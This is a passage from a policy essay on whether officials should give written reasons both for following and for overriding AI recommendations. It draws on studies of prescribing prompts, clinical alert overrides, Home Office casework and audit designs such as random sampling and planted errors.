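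Neither study involved advice from a machine, and neither did the largest trial of written reasons, which Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. Over 18 months, 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles tried different ways to stop doctors prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. One was a prompt in the electronic record that asked doctors who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If a doctor left the box empty, the record showed that the doctor had given no justification. Doctors who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

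Prescribing fell from 23% to 5% of such visits in the practices with the prompt, and from 24% to 13% in the practices with no intervention. Meeker and colleagues therefore credited the prompt with a reduction of about 7 percentage points.

This is good evidence that requiring reasons for only one option moves choices towards the other. It is weaker evidence that giving reasons makes people think, because the prompt also made prescribing slower and exposed doctors to the judgement of colleagues who might read the record. In another part of the trial, doctors wrote nothing but received regular emails comparing their prescribing with their peers', and prescribing fell by about 5 points. Concern for their reputation could therefore account for much of the prompt's effect. A pop-up message that suggested other treatments, which also required no writing, had no statistically significant effect.

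The effect didn't last either. In the year after the prompts stopped, prescribing rose from 6% to 10% in the practices that had used them, while it kept falling in the practices that had no intervention. If the doctors had learned to assess these infections better, the improvement should have lasted.

Requiring reasons for only one choice made sense here because the prompt appeared only for infections where medical guidelines advise against antibiotics. Its designers knew which choice was nearly always right. An agency that requires reasons only for overrides assumes that its tool is right as often as those guidelines.

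Tao and colleagues did not test a rule requiring reasons for only one choice. If they had required reasons only for rejections, the students might have accepted even more than 65% of the flawed suggestions, and more of the sound ones too. With reasons required only for acceptances, both rates would probably have fallen, as prescriptions did. A trial that randomly assigned people to one of four rules (no reasons, reasons for accepting, reasons for rejecting, or reasons for both) would show how much of the benefit comes from thinking and how much from avoiding the form. No such trial of AI advice appears to exist, and no trial seems to have tested requiring officials to give reasons for following it.

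### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring written reasons is only one way to make reviewers think about AI advice. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experimental study of fact-checking, most remedies for over-reliance on AI either push people to consider the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is, usually by explaining its output.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations of AI advice don't reduce over-reliance on their own, and may increase it by making people trust the system more. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations can help when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An IPIC explanation that reads "no barrier to removal found" might reassure the caseworker, while one that links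 to the date of the last medical report would save him from having to look for it.

The best-known experiment on making people consider the evidence is by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. One group had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. A second group had to wait for the advice, and a third had to click to request it. Participants in these three groups accepted wrong advice less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation.

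Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that surveys its staff about new software may drop the useful one. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, much as Tao and colleagues feared that reasons would mostly help the well prepared.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice has also helped in a setting closer to government. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before reaching their own view.

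If officials record their own decision before they see the tool's advice, as the EDPS suggests, the record also shows whether they agreed with the tool or gave way to it. A reason written after they have seen the advice can't show this, however fluent it is. When officials change their minds, it is worth asking them why.

However, the 1989 experiment suggests a risk in deciding first. People who have committed to a position tend to defend it, so an official who has recorded "stop" may stick to it when the tool gives him a good reason to proceed. Deciding first could then reduce wrong adoptions but increase wrong overrides. In Tao's classroom, writing reasons did not lead students to accept fewer of the sound suggestions.

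Deciding first also uses up most of the time that the tool was meant to save. A benefits officer who has already read the whole file and reached a decision gains only a second opinion from the tool. That may be worth having when the decision is serious, but an agency that bought the tool to clear a backlog is unlikely to accept this approach for every case.

### Selective adherence

Officials may also adopt advice selectively, as the guide by Zerilli and colleagues warned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to adopt advice more often when it matches their stereotypes. They tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, in which participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Participants received advice from an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that should have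 made them doubt the advice.

Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three experiments. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow negative advice when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

This pattern disappeared in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, their caution could fade once press coverage of the scandal ends. Alternatively, civil servants may be less prone to the bias at any time, or they may have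 known which answers the researchers would approve of.

An override-only duty leaves such adoptions unexplained. Under a symmetric duty, an official who adopts harsh advice about a minority teacher would have to give reasons, and if Liu is right about judges, writing them might make him less biased. But he could truthfully write that the score was low. To see the bias, somebody would have to compare that file with the files of teachers with equally low scores whose contracts he renewed. Those renewals went against the advice, so even an override-only duty would have put the reasons for them on file.

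## When do written reasons become paperwork?

Written reasons become paperwork when officials write them only to complete the form and nobody uses them. Some of the students in Tao's experiment used stock phrases even though they had only eight suggestions to judge, and officials with hundreds of cases have far more reason to do so. No study seems to have followed a single reasons box from its introduction to its decline, so the evidence for each stage comes from a different office or hospital.

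### How a reasons box decays

Written reasons start to become paperwork when officials have too many cases. The Home Office makes some people on immigration bail wear or carry GPS devices, mostly ankle tags, and its policy requires an official to review each case every three months. *‘Constantly on edge’* (Hynes and Leslie, 2023), a report for a legal charity that wants immigration tagging to end, draws on official statistics and freedom-of-information replies. It reports that the number of people on these devices grew by 56% in the year to September 2023, to 4,136. Between January and late July 2023, staff completed 3,657 reviews, about one for each person, when the policy required at least two. A year earlier, the UK's borders inspectorate had linked late reviews to staff shortages in ICIBI's *An inspection of the global positioning system GPS electronic monitoring*. A new requirement to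 record reasons would have added work for staff who were already behind.

Managers then set targets to deal with the volume. Tuckett (2026), the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, although none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. In a survey that month of the officials who decide asylum claims, 84% of the 252 who answered said that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Senior managers told the inspectors that both mattered equally.

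The unhappiest staff may have been the most likely to answer. But staff had told inspectors much the same in ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021*, saying they had no time to consider the "face behind the case". One of them, quoted in EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration releases inspection report*, said the constant focus on statistics made people take shortcuts. Staff working to a target for finished decisions get the same credit whether they write their reasons carefully or carelessly.

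Written reasons seem to be weakest where nobody will complain, as when people are granted asylum and so don't appeal. Tuckett's inspectors found that 11 of the 102 cases they examined had gone through a streamlined process, and many of these had no note explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that the reasons for granting refugee status were in another part of its casework system, and that it had since stopped using the process for adults. In a separate, small check, the department's own specialists reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and thought that 37 lacked enough evidence and were therefore probably wrong.

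Next, reasons turn into stock phrases, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and often makes them give a reason if they dismiss a warning, which is an override-only duty. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined every such warning at two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Staff dismissed 95% of the 4.4 million warnings.

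Staff who dismissed a warning had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type more in a box. The most common choice, for 43% of dismissals, was "physician approved override", from which a reader learns only that a doctor dismissed the warning. For another 38%, staff chose an option recording that they had selected no reason. They typed something in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were gibberish, such as a single letter or "CCCC".

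The warnings were partly to blame. Four-fifths of them were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor who made up nine milligrams of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several at once. Unlike the Polish counsellors, who had to type a justification that their ministry could check, these doctors clearly weren't discouraged from dismissing warnings by having to choose a reason.

Stock phrases can also sound sensible. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, doctors gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 44% of 496 dismissed warnings. They explained only 3.6% in their own words. Somebody could at least check the promise to monitor against later test results.

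Officials may also use stock phrases because they don't know how to write anything better. In Tuckett's survey, 60% of decision-makers said their training had not equipped them to write refusals effectively. The caseworker whose file has the self-harm marker might cite the medical report at first and a few months later write "marker considered, no barrier", which would fit any file with a marker.

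Supervisors could stop written reasons from becoming paperwork by reading them, but they have targets too. The Home Office cut its target for checking asylum decisions from 3.5% to 2%, and added a 2% check of interviews. An official who writes, say, 200 decisions a year can therefore expect somebody to read about four. Senior caseworkers were supposed to do a second round of checks, but a number of units were not doing them. Where they did, only 38% of the decisions were satisfactory. Officials also rarely learned what happened on appeal, because the department had been unable to send appeal results back to the units since it changed its casework system.

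Once written reasons become paperwork, the record mainly serves to defend whoever created it. The Home Office rated the first level of quality checks in asylum units as "limited", then raised the rating to "moderate" without taking the quality scores into account. It also planned to report decisions containing significant or even critical errors as "correct decisions with errors" if the outcome was probably right.

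### What the writing costs

The electronic-monitoring reviews provide a realistic number of cases for estimating how long written reasons would take. According to Home Office figures obtained by Hynes and Leslie, officials carried out 1,768 reviews in the 12 weeks from 22 May to 14 August 2023 and kept the monitoring unchanged in 87% of them. The department's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, the second system in Privacy International's complaint, assisted all reviews during this period. If officials had spent three minutes writing a reason for each review, the total would have been about 88 hours. This estimate assumes that three minutes is enough and that all of the writing would have been additional to what officials already did.

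The equivalent of 7.57 full-time staff did nothing but reviews. Assuming a 37-hour week and no holidays, they had about 3,360 hours in those 12 weeks, or 1.9 hours per review, so the reasons would have taken up only 2.6% of their time.

Whether writing reasons is worthwhile depends on how many wrong decisions it would prevent. A person whose tag should have come off has to wear it for at least three more months, until the next review. Nobody has published an error rate for these reviews. The table assumes rates of 5% and 1%, partly because Tuckett reports that routine checks found 6% of asylum decisions probably wrong or in breach of a special policy such as safeguarding.

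| Reviews that wrongly keep the tag | Share of these that writing a reason would prevent | People helped in 12 weeks | Staff hours per person helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37%, as in Tao's classroom | 33 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 2 | 50 |
| 1% | 2% | Fewer than 1 | 250 |

The first two columns are assumptions. It seems reasonable for an official to spend ten hours to spare somebody three months on a tag, but if it took 250 hours to do the same, that time would be better spent on almost any other check. Once officials fill a reasons box with stock phrases, it belongs in the bottom row or below it, because it still takes some time but prevents almost nothing.

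The duty also makes other people wait longer for a review, unless the office hires somebody to do the extra work. At 1.9 hours each, 88 hours would have been enough for about 46 reviews, and 622 were overdue in July 2023. Since 13% of reviews ended or eased the monitoring, the duty in the second row of the table would have helped nine people and delayed relief for about six. This makes the case for it much closer than it looks from the 2.6% alone.

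Late reviews also carry a legal risk. In *Mark Nelson, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State*, the Upper Tribunal held that regular reviews are integral to lawful monitoring, and that failing to carry them out undermines the legality of continuing it. An agency that delayed reviews to improve its reasons could therefore end up tagging people unlawfully, even if it explained each decision well.

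Ending monitoring is harder than continuing it, and not only because of time. A middle-ranking official could sign off an ordinary review, but a proposal to end a person's tagging had to go to someone more senior. Asking officials to give a reason for either decision would leave that difference in place.

### When software writes the reasons

Generative AI could cut the three minutes to a few seconds. The Home Office does not allow staff to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in asylum interviews or decisions, but Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had misused tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but nobody has published how many there were. In the survey, 38 of the 252 decision-makers said they had used an AI tool other than the department's two approved ones, but the results don't show which tools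 or what for. This is good evidence that misuse happens, but it gives little indication of how often.

In the essay *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the American law professor Pasquale (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service for disputed unemployment claims. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply its own analysis. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue the document. A referee who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

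Every ruling under this plan would come with reasons, so the plan would formally satisfy a duty to give reasons both for following and for overriding recommendations. Yet all the effort and scrutiny would fall on referees who disagreed. A rule that only requires reasons to exist can't prevent this, because the software supplies them when the referee agrees.

In *Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri worry about software that scores benefit claims by the words in them, without understanding what they mean. Nobody may be able to give an intelligible reason for the score, but an agency could ask generative AI to write a plausible one.

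Without AI, written reasons were useful even when nobody enforced them properly, because the easiest way to write a specific sentence about a medical report was to open the report. A specific sentence was therefore fair evidence that the official had looked. A language model with access to the file can produce the same sentence for an official who has looked at nothing, and an equally fluent one for the opposite decision. The official also loses whatever benefit Tao's students got from searching for a reason themselves.

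Pasquale thinks the law should often require a human to work out the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes cases, such as a ticket for a driver caught on camera running a red light. In most other cases, he objects to comparing AI to a human clerk who drafts for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world he has some experience of, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text. He also argues that an AI cannot appreciate what a refusal would mean for the applicant.

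The part about experience is less convincing for a caseworker who never meets the people in his files. Pasquale takes a better argument from an Australian case, Tickner v Chapman. A minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred, and he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he could have help finding out what the representations said, but had to know their contents and form his own view. This requirement doesn't depend on who wrote the summary or whether it was accurate. A minister who signs reasons he hasn't thought about has failed in his duty even if the reasons are good.

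Rubber-stamping is older than computers, and Adam Samaha, another American law professor, argues that it can be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions without using too many resources. Pasquale's answer is to appoint more decision-makers, though funding them may be difficult. Pasquale also accepts that it may be very difficult to find out afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left them to a machine. Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to check this, but doubts that auditors could define rubber-stamping or verify it cheaply.

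Courts may not catch the problem either. In Nevada, a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, and experts quoted in the press feared that it could not overturn a mistake the referee had signed without checking. Ng (2025), in *Combatting the Code book forum*, agrees with Pasquale that reasons not given by a human are only an imitation of accountability.

### Better cover than silence

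A copied reason can leave the person affected worse off than no written reason. Suppose the review tool recommends keeping a man on an ankle tag. The tool's harm score and the length of his prison sentence put him in one of five tiers, whose expected tagging periods range from three months to two years. The man's health has got worse, so the caseworker doubts that the tag is still justified. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation without writing a reason and the man's lawyer later challenges it, the caseworker has nothing to point to to defend it.

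If the official has to give a reason, he can copy one from the screen: "Tier two. Expected period not yet complete. Monitoring remains proportionate." The first two statements are true, and the reason reads as if he had applied the policy. But the Home Office's guidance describes the periods as "purely indicative", so he was supposed to decide whether this man's circumstances called for a shorter one. A manager who checks only that the box is filled in will accept it.

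In the earlier model, the official expected 4 units of blame for wrongly adopting a recommendation (a 40% chance of exposure, with 10 units if exposed) and 10 for wrongly overriding one. A tidy record that halved the 4 made him more willing to defer. How much he can rely on this protection depends on whether anyone checks the record. Suppose, using invented figures, that a copied reason cuts the blame for an exposed error from 10 to 5 if the reviewer reads only the reason, but raises it to 20 if the reviewer compares it with the file and finds that the official ignored a medical letter. Assume also that the paperwork is the same whether he adopts or overrides.

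| Rule | Errors that came to light where someone compares the reason with the file | Expected blame for a wrong adoption | Adopts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | None to compare | 4 | 0.29 |
| Reasons for both choices | None | 2 | 0.17 |
| Reasons for both choices | One in three | 4 | 0.29 |
| Reasons for both choices | All | 8 | 0.44 |

With these figures, a symmetric duty makes defensive deference worse unless somebody checks at least a third of the exposed errors against the file. That is less demanding than it sounds, because it covers only cases where something has already gone wrong, and people look harder at those. But a manager who only confirms that the box is filled in still falls well short of it.

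The result also depends on penalizing a false or copied reason more heavily than a missing one. If a reviewer who found one imposed the same 10-unit penalty as for an empty box, the duty could never raise the official's threshold, however many files people checked, because a false or copied reason would protect him when nobody checked and add no penalty when somebody did.

This argument comes from a model, and no experiment seems to have tested whether a copied reason reduces blame. Lawyers and journalists may be harder to satisfy than managers. Signing a sentence he doesn't believe might also trouble the caseworker more than clicking "accept", in which case he would defer less often. But the agency also benefits from the sentence, which could add to the false sense of security that Green describes.

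### When poor reasons are still useful

People who favour the duty can reply that even a poor reason, unlike an empty box, can be sampled, compared with others and held against its author. In the hospital study, for example, Alsaidan and colleagues needed the 4.2 million reasons stored by the software to show that the system of reasons had collapsed. If the software had recorded dismissals without reasons, the hospitals would have known only how often staff dismissed the warnings.

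But they learned from the reasons only that the reasons were bad, not that the decisions were. Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 dismissals against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate, although most of the reasons in the system as a whole were meaningless. Dismissals of allergy warnings had the worst results. When the allergy was newly recorded, only 16 of 37 dismissals were judged appropriate. The pharmacists based these judgments on the type of warning and the patient's record, not on anything the doctors had written.

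The asylum figures show a similar gap between reasons and results. In the year to October 2025, Tuckett reports, checkers marked 40% of sampled decisions as unsatisfactory but with the right outcome, and 6% as unsatisfactory and wrong. A supervisor who looks for badly reasoned files will therefore mostly find decisions that he would not reverse. (The checkers may have missed some wrong ones, since a fact that never reached the file can't make a decision look wrong.)

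Comparing reasons works best when the bad ones are identical, because a computer search can then find them. AI can word the same empty reason differently every time, so the reviewer has to check what each reason claims. For example, a reviewer can compare "The doctor's letter of 3 March finds no current risk" with the letter, even if software wrote the sentence, but has nothing to compare with "The vulnerability marker has been carefully considered".

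Officials can be held to account for the reasons they write only while they are still in the job. Asylum decision-makers typically left after about 11 months, and most of them left the civil service altogether. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* that people challenging other kinds of immigration decision can wait 12 months or more for an internal review. If asylum challenges took as long, the typical decision-maker would have left before anyone disproved their reasons.

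Disproving a reason doesn't always change the decision either. In an administrative review, the Home Office can withdraw or replace one of its reasons and still uphold the refusal. Sometimes the other reasons are enough to justify that. But if the department can always supply a better reason later, the official has less need to find a good one at the start.

The reply is strongest where somebody outside the office will test the reason. A Home Office unit reviews some asylum refusals before they reach a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74% contained a wrong or partly flawed decision. The duty to give written reasons for refusals hadn't prevented these mistakes, but the reasons gave the unit something to check against the file, and the coming hearing gave it a motive to check. No hearing follows an accepted IPIC recommendation, so unless the agency arranges for somebody to read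 the reasons for accepting it, the official can safely assume that nobody will.

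## How could a symmetric duty be written and checked?

A symmetric duty could fit into two sentences of guidance. Before deciding, the official would write down a fact he checked in the file and a fact that would have changed his decision, whether or not he then followed the system's recommendation. Because software can now write these answers, it is harder to check that he meant them. The agency would therefore also need checks that don't rely on what officials write, and officials would need to know that a well-founded override won't count against them.

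### Who has proposed one

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) make the plainest proposal in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a preprint textbook. To counter automation bias, they propose requiring "a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement". They also recommend having officials form a view before seeing the recommendation, keeping workloads low enough that officials have time to think, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. They describe these remedies as known, but the studies they cite alongside them show that the bias exists, not that written reasons for agreeing reduce it.

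Lumbroso, who objected that Virginia's judges could ignore a risk score without explanation, is more specific about what a reason should contain. Writing mainly about people who delegate software work to AI agents, he wants every consequential choice to come with a "falsifier", the condition under which it would have gone the other way, stated so that an outsider can test it. His full record also includes the options, the recommendation, the rationale and the writer's confidence. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been the same whatever its content, and argues that a record without a falsifier can't be told apart from one.

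Falsifiers are easy to get wrong. When he audited ten from live projects, all ten stated the consequence of reversing the decision ("we lose a week") instead of what would justify reversing it. He acknowledges that his position paper rests on one practitioner's work, with no controlled comparison.

No government, parliament or campaign group appears to have proposed a general duty to explain decisions to follow AI recommendations. The nearest official text is *Human review*, part of the AI auditing guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides "including the reasons why", which is the usual one-sided rule. But in a separate passage about reviewers who might introduce errors into a system, it expects organisations to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. On a broad reading, that includes decisions to follow the AI. In March 2026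 the ICO opened a consultation on its wider guidance about automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, so it has had an opportunity to make this explicit.

### One form, filled in twice

Suppose the Home Office replaced IPIC's rejection menu with a short form that the caseworker must complete before accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The table shows two completed versions of the form for the woman with the self-harm marker. Both accept the recommendation, and all the details are invented.

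| Field | Filled in badly | Filled in well |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that mattered most, and where it is | Criteria met. Vulnerability marker considered. | The medical report of 3 March, page 2, finds no current risk of self-harm. |
| The strongest fact on the other side | None. | The marker is still open, and she missed a GP appointment in April. |
| What would have changed the decision | If this is wrong, we would have to restart the case. | A report more than six months old, or any mental health referral since March. I would have put the case on hold and asked for a new assessment. |

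The bad version is boilerplate, and its last line makes the mistake that Lumbroso found in his own records. If any entry in the good version is false, a reader can prove it. If page 2 says something else, the caseworker didn't read it. If a hospital referred the woman in April, he should have stopped, by his own written account.

The last field also helps whoever handles the case next. If a referral arrives in June, a new caseworker can see that it removes the reason for the decision, even if the previous caseworker has left.

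An override would use the same form and take about as long. The caseworker might write that the report finds a current risk, that her documents are otherwise in order, and that he would have proceeded if a later report had found no risk.

A stated fact is useful because someone can check it. In one of Lumbroso's software projects, a draft record recommended switching an option off by default. A collaborator checked the code, found the option had been off since 2022, and they withdrew the recommendation. If the draft had only claimed the change would make the software more reliable, the collaborator would have had less to check.

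It is much harder to check whether a different fact would have changed the caseworker's mind. Lumbroso proposes a test for AI agents in which a second reader uses the record to predict what the agent would do if one fact changed. Somebody then changes that fact and runs the same model again. He has not yet run the test, and he points out that nobody can rerun a judge. An agency could approximate the test by sending the caseworker an invented file some months later, similar to the woman's but with a medical report nine months old. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation without comment, the condition he wrote down probably wasn't guiding him. One mismatch proves little, since he might have been tired or have changed his mind for a good reason.

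### Every case, or only some

Requiring reasons in every case is simple and makes the official think each time, but it can take too much time. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who approves about 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans. At three minutes each, writing the reasons would take 15 hours a day.

Reviewers who try to check everything may also do it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small, dealt with marking, and recorded how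 participants felt about their approaches, so they are only weak evidence about casework.

Requiring reasons for only a random sample of decisions would save time. For the agency with 10,000 recommendations a year, explaining one decision in ten would take about 83 hours instead of more than 800. But if every override needs a reason and only a tenth of adoptions do, an official can avoid the form nine times out of ten by agreeing with the system. The computer should select the case before the official decides, and the official should have to give reasons whether he follows the recommendation or overrides it. Research on accountability suggests that he should also know from the start that any case may be selected. The agency would lose some of the fault reports that override reasons provide, but it could keep an optional one-line box for reporting errors in the tool.

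Every high-stakes case should require a reason. The stakes should depend on what can happen to the person next rather than on how the agency describes its tool, because an agency can always call it a way of sorting files. An accepted IPIC recommendation would count as high-stakes if it could lead to detention without another official reviewing the case afresh.

An agency might instead require reasons only when the system's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar design, in which a yellow flag warns the official that a prediction is uncertain. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups that are under-represented in the training data, so the flags would fall more often on them. In lending, for example, applicants with thin credit histories may trigger more flags. Sargeant and colleagues think this could amount to unlawful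 indirect discrimination in the UK if it put a protected group at a disadvantage that the organisation could not justify. They still prefer flags to withholding uncertain predictions, though they don't know whether flags improve decisions. A duty triggered by uncertainty would raise the same discrimination problem and miss errors in predictions rated as certain, while requiring reasons in a random sample of cases would avoid both faults.

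### Before or after the advice, boxes or prose

*DOCUEVAL* (2025), which describes a tool for evaluating documents with a language model, shows one way to combine an official's own view with a written reason. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences.

An agency could ask for reasons only when the official's initial view differs from the system's recommendation, whichever he finally adopts. If he agreed with the system in 85 of 100 cases before seeing its answer, he would have to write 15 explanations instead of 100. The other 85 wouldn't need explanations because he had reached the same answer independently. He would have to explain switching to the system's answer as fully as keeping his own, so he couldn't save effort by switching.

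Every IPIC recommendation proposes action against somebody, so a caseworker could still avoid ever having to explain himself by always entering "proceed" as his own view. The planted errors described below would expose this.

Software can count and compare structured fields, and can reject an entry that cites no document. But a menu makes it easy to pick the least informative option, as hospital staff did when they chose "physician approved override". A free-text box lets the official record an unusual fact, but he can also fill it with gibberish. A reasonable compromise is to have him select the document from the file and then write one sentence about what he found in it. DOCUEVAL presents the AI's reasons in much the same way, with extracts from the source document and links to policy clauses, so that the reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

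Some good reasons don't come from a document. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guide for organisations, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities. An algorithm has scored the applicant 9 based on his cover letter, and the interviewer starts to doubt herself because her impression is harder to explain than a number. A form that accepted only documents as reasons would make this worse, so forms should also accept observations, such as "he could not describe a decision he had made without his manager". A reader can't check that against the file as easily, but could compare it with another interviewer's notes.

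### Who reads the reasons

At least one person who reads the reasons should be able to change the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes layers of oversight for a system that evaluates job applicants from transcribed interviews. Front-line overseers can ignore the AI's assessment of an applicant and make their own. Others watch the whole system and can stop the evaluation, and compliance staff can also propose ways to fix unfairness. Front-line overseers report their work to the other layers. If thirty reviewers separately report that the transcript garbled an applicant's answers, someone who reads all thirty reports may notice that the software fails on certain accents, which no single reviewer would know.

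The agency should also decide in advance how it will act on the findings. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on how uncertain AI outputs reach human reviewers, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It did not test how well the reviewers performed. For IPIC, the Home Office might commit to suspending a rule if readers find that more than one in twenty sampled adoptions under it were wrong.

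The person affected may be the best person to check the reason, because she knows whether the facts are right. If the woman with the marker received the caseworker's reason, she could reply that she had been in hospital since the report he relied on. The Home Office might object that early notice would help people evade removal, but it could disclose the reason with the first decision it has to tell her about, while she could still answer it.

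### A minister and a sanctions list

Suppose an AI system recommends that a minister freeze a shipping magnate's assets because of his payments to a company already under sanctions. The minister has ten minutes and will not read the bank records. These entries are also invented.

| Field | Filled in badly | Filled in well |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that mattered most, and how we know it | The system reports a high-confidence match, and officials agree. | He made two payments in January. Officials confirmed both from bank records, not from the system's summary. |
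| The strongest fact on the other side | It would look weak not to act. | He says he sold the ship last year, and the buyer may be genuine. |
| What would have changed the decision | A change in foreign policy. | Proof that the buyer is independent of him, or that the payments settled an older debt. |

A minister most needs to know how officials know the fact. If they took it from the system, their agreement adds nothing to the recommendation. A minister who has to fill in this field has a reason to ask them.

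The form would add to existing law. Under the UK's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is involved in the targeted activity, and must give that person a statement of reasons. The statement gives the case against the person, but it need not include whether anyone confirmed that case independently of a computer.

Secrecy makes reasons harder to disclose, but not harder to write. The minister could sign a full version for a reader with security clearance and a shorter one for the person concerned. The 2018 Act already lets ministers leave sensitive material out of the statement. The shipping magnate can't correct a fact he never sees, so the cleared reader has to look for an innocent explanation on his behalf. That reader should not work for the team that runs the system.

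Urgency is a better reason for keeping the record short. Money can leave a bank within minutes of a rumour, so the minister might at first record only the deciding fact and how officials know it, then complete the form within a few days. British sanctions law suggests a way to enforce that deadline. Since 2022, an urgent procedure has let ministers copy certain allies' sanctions, but the listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister extends or confirms it. An urgent adoption of an AI recommendation could likewise lapse unless the minister completes the form.

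Members of a committee may agree on a decision for different reasons, and, as in Dover, the minutes may not show which reasons they shared. A committee could avoid this by voting on a written reason as well as on the decision, and by recording the competing reasons if none has a majority. Ministers keep their disagreements private, so their record could give the reasons without names. Members could also note their own views before the chair reveals the recommendation, which would show whether the recommendation had changed the group's view.

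A year after the minister freezes the magnate's assets, somebody can check whether the payments were real and whether the buyer was independent. That won't settle for certain whether the freeze was right, because nobody can see what the magnate would have done without it. The minister could also predict something observable, for instance that the ship will stop calling at a particular port within six months. If the ship keeps calling there, he has a reason to look at the case again, although he may still have been right to act.

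### Checks that do not depend on prose

The simplest check is to have a second official decide a random sample of the cases where the first official followed the recommendation, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This check doesn't depend on how well the first official writes reasons. If the two officials disagree, a third person looks at the file.

Small samples provide little evidence about individual officials. If 5% of an official's adoptions are wrong, a sample of four has only a 19% chance of including a wrong one, while a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. At an error rate of 1%, a 95% chance requires about 300 cases. An agency should therefore use sampling to judge an office or a tool, and should be slow to draw conclusions about one caseworker.

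Override rates are easy to track, but two offices with the same rate may perform very differently, as in the earlier comparison. Changes in reviewers' behavior are more informative. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching whether reviewers spend less time per case while approving just as many, whether they disagree less often as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. IPIC could log whether a caseworker opened the medical report before accepting. If he cites page 2 of a report that he never opened, the log is strong evidence against his reason, however well software wrote it.

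Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse it to judge staff, and that people learn to satisfy whatever managers measure. For example, a caseworker who knows about the log can open every document for two seconds.

Planted errors, which work like the fictional weapons in airport X-rays, are harder to game. The ICO's guidance lists a version of this, "mystery shopping", among its options, but describes giving reviewers deliberately misleading information if they disagree with the AI. That seems to test the wrong people, because an official who always agrees would never be tested.

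Suppose a caseworker receives ten planted errors over several months and must catch seven to pass. The table shows his chance of passing, given the share of errors he catches on average, for this test and for one in which he must catch 13 out of 20.

| Share of errors he usually catches | Passes with 7 out of 10 | Passes with 13 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% | 42% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% |

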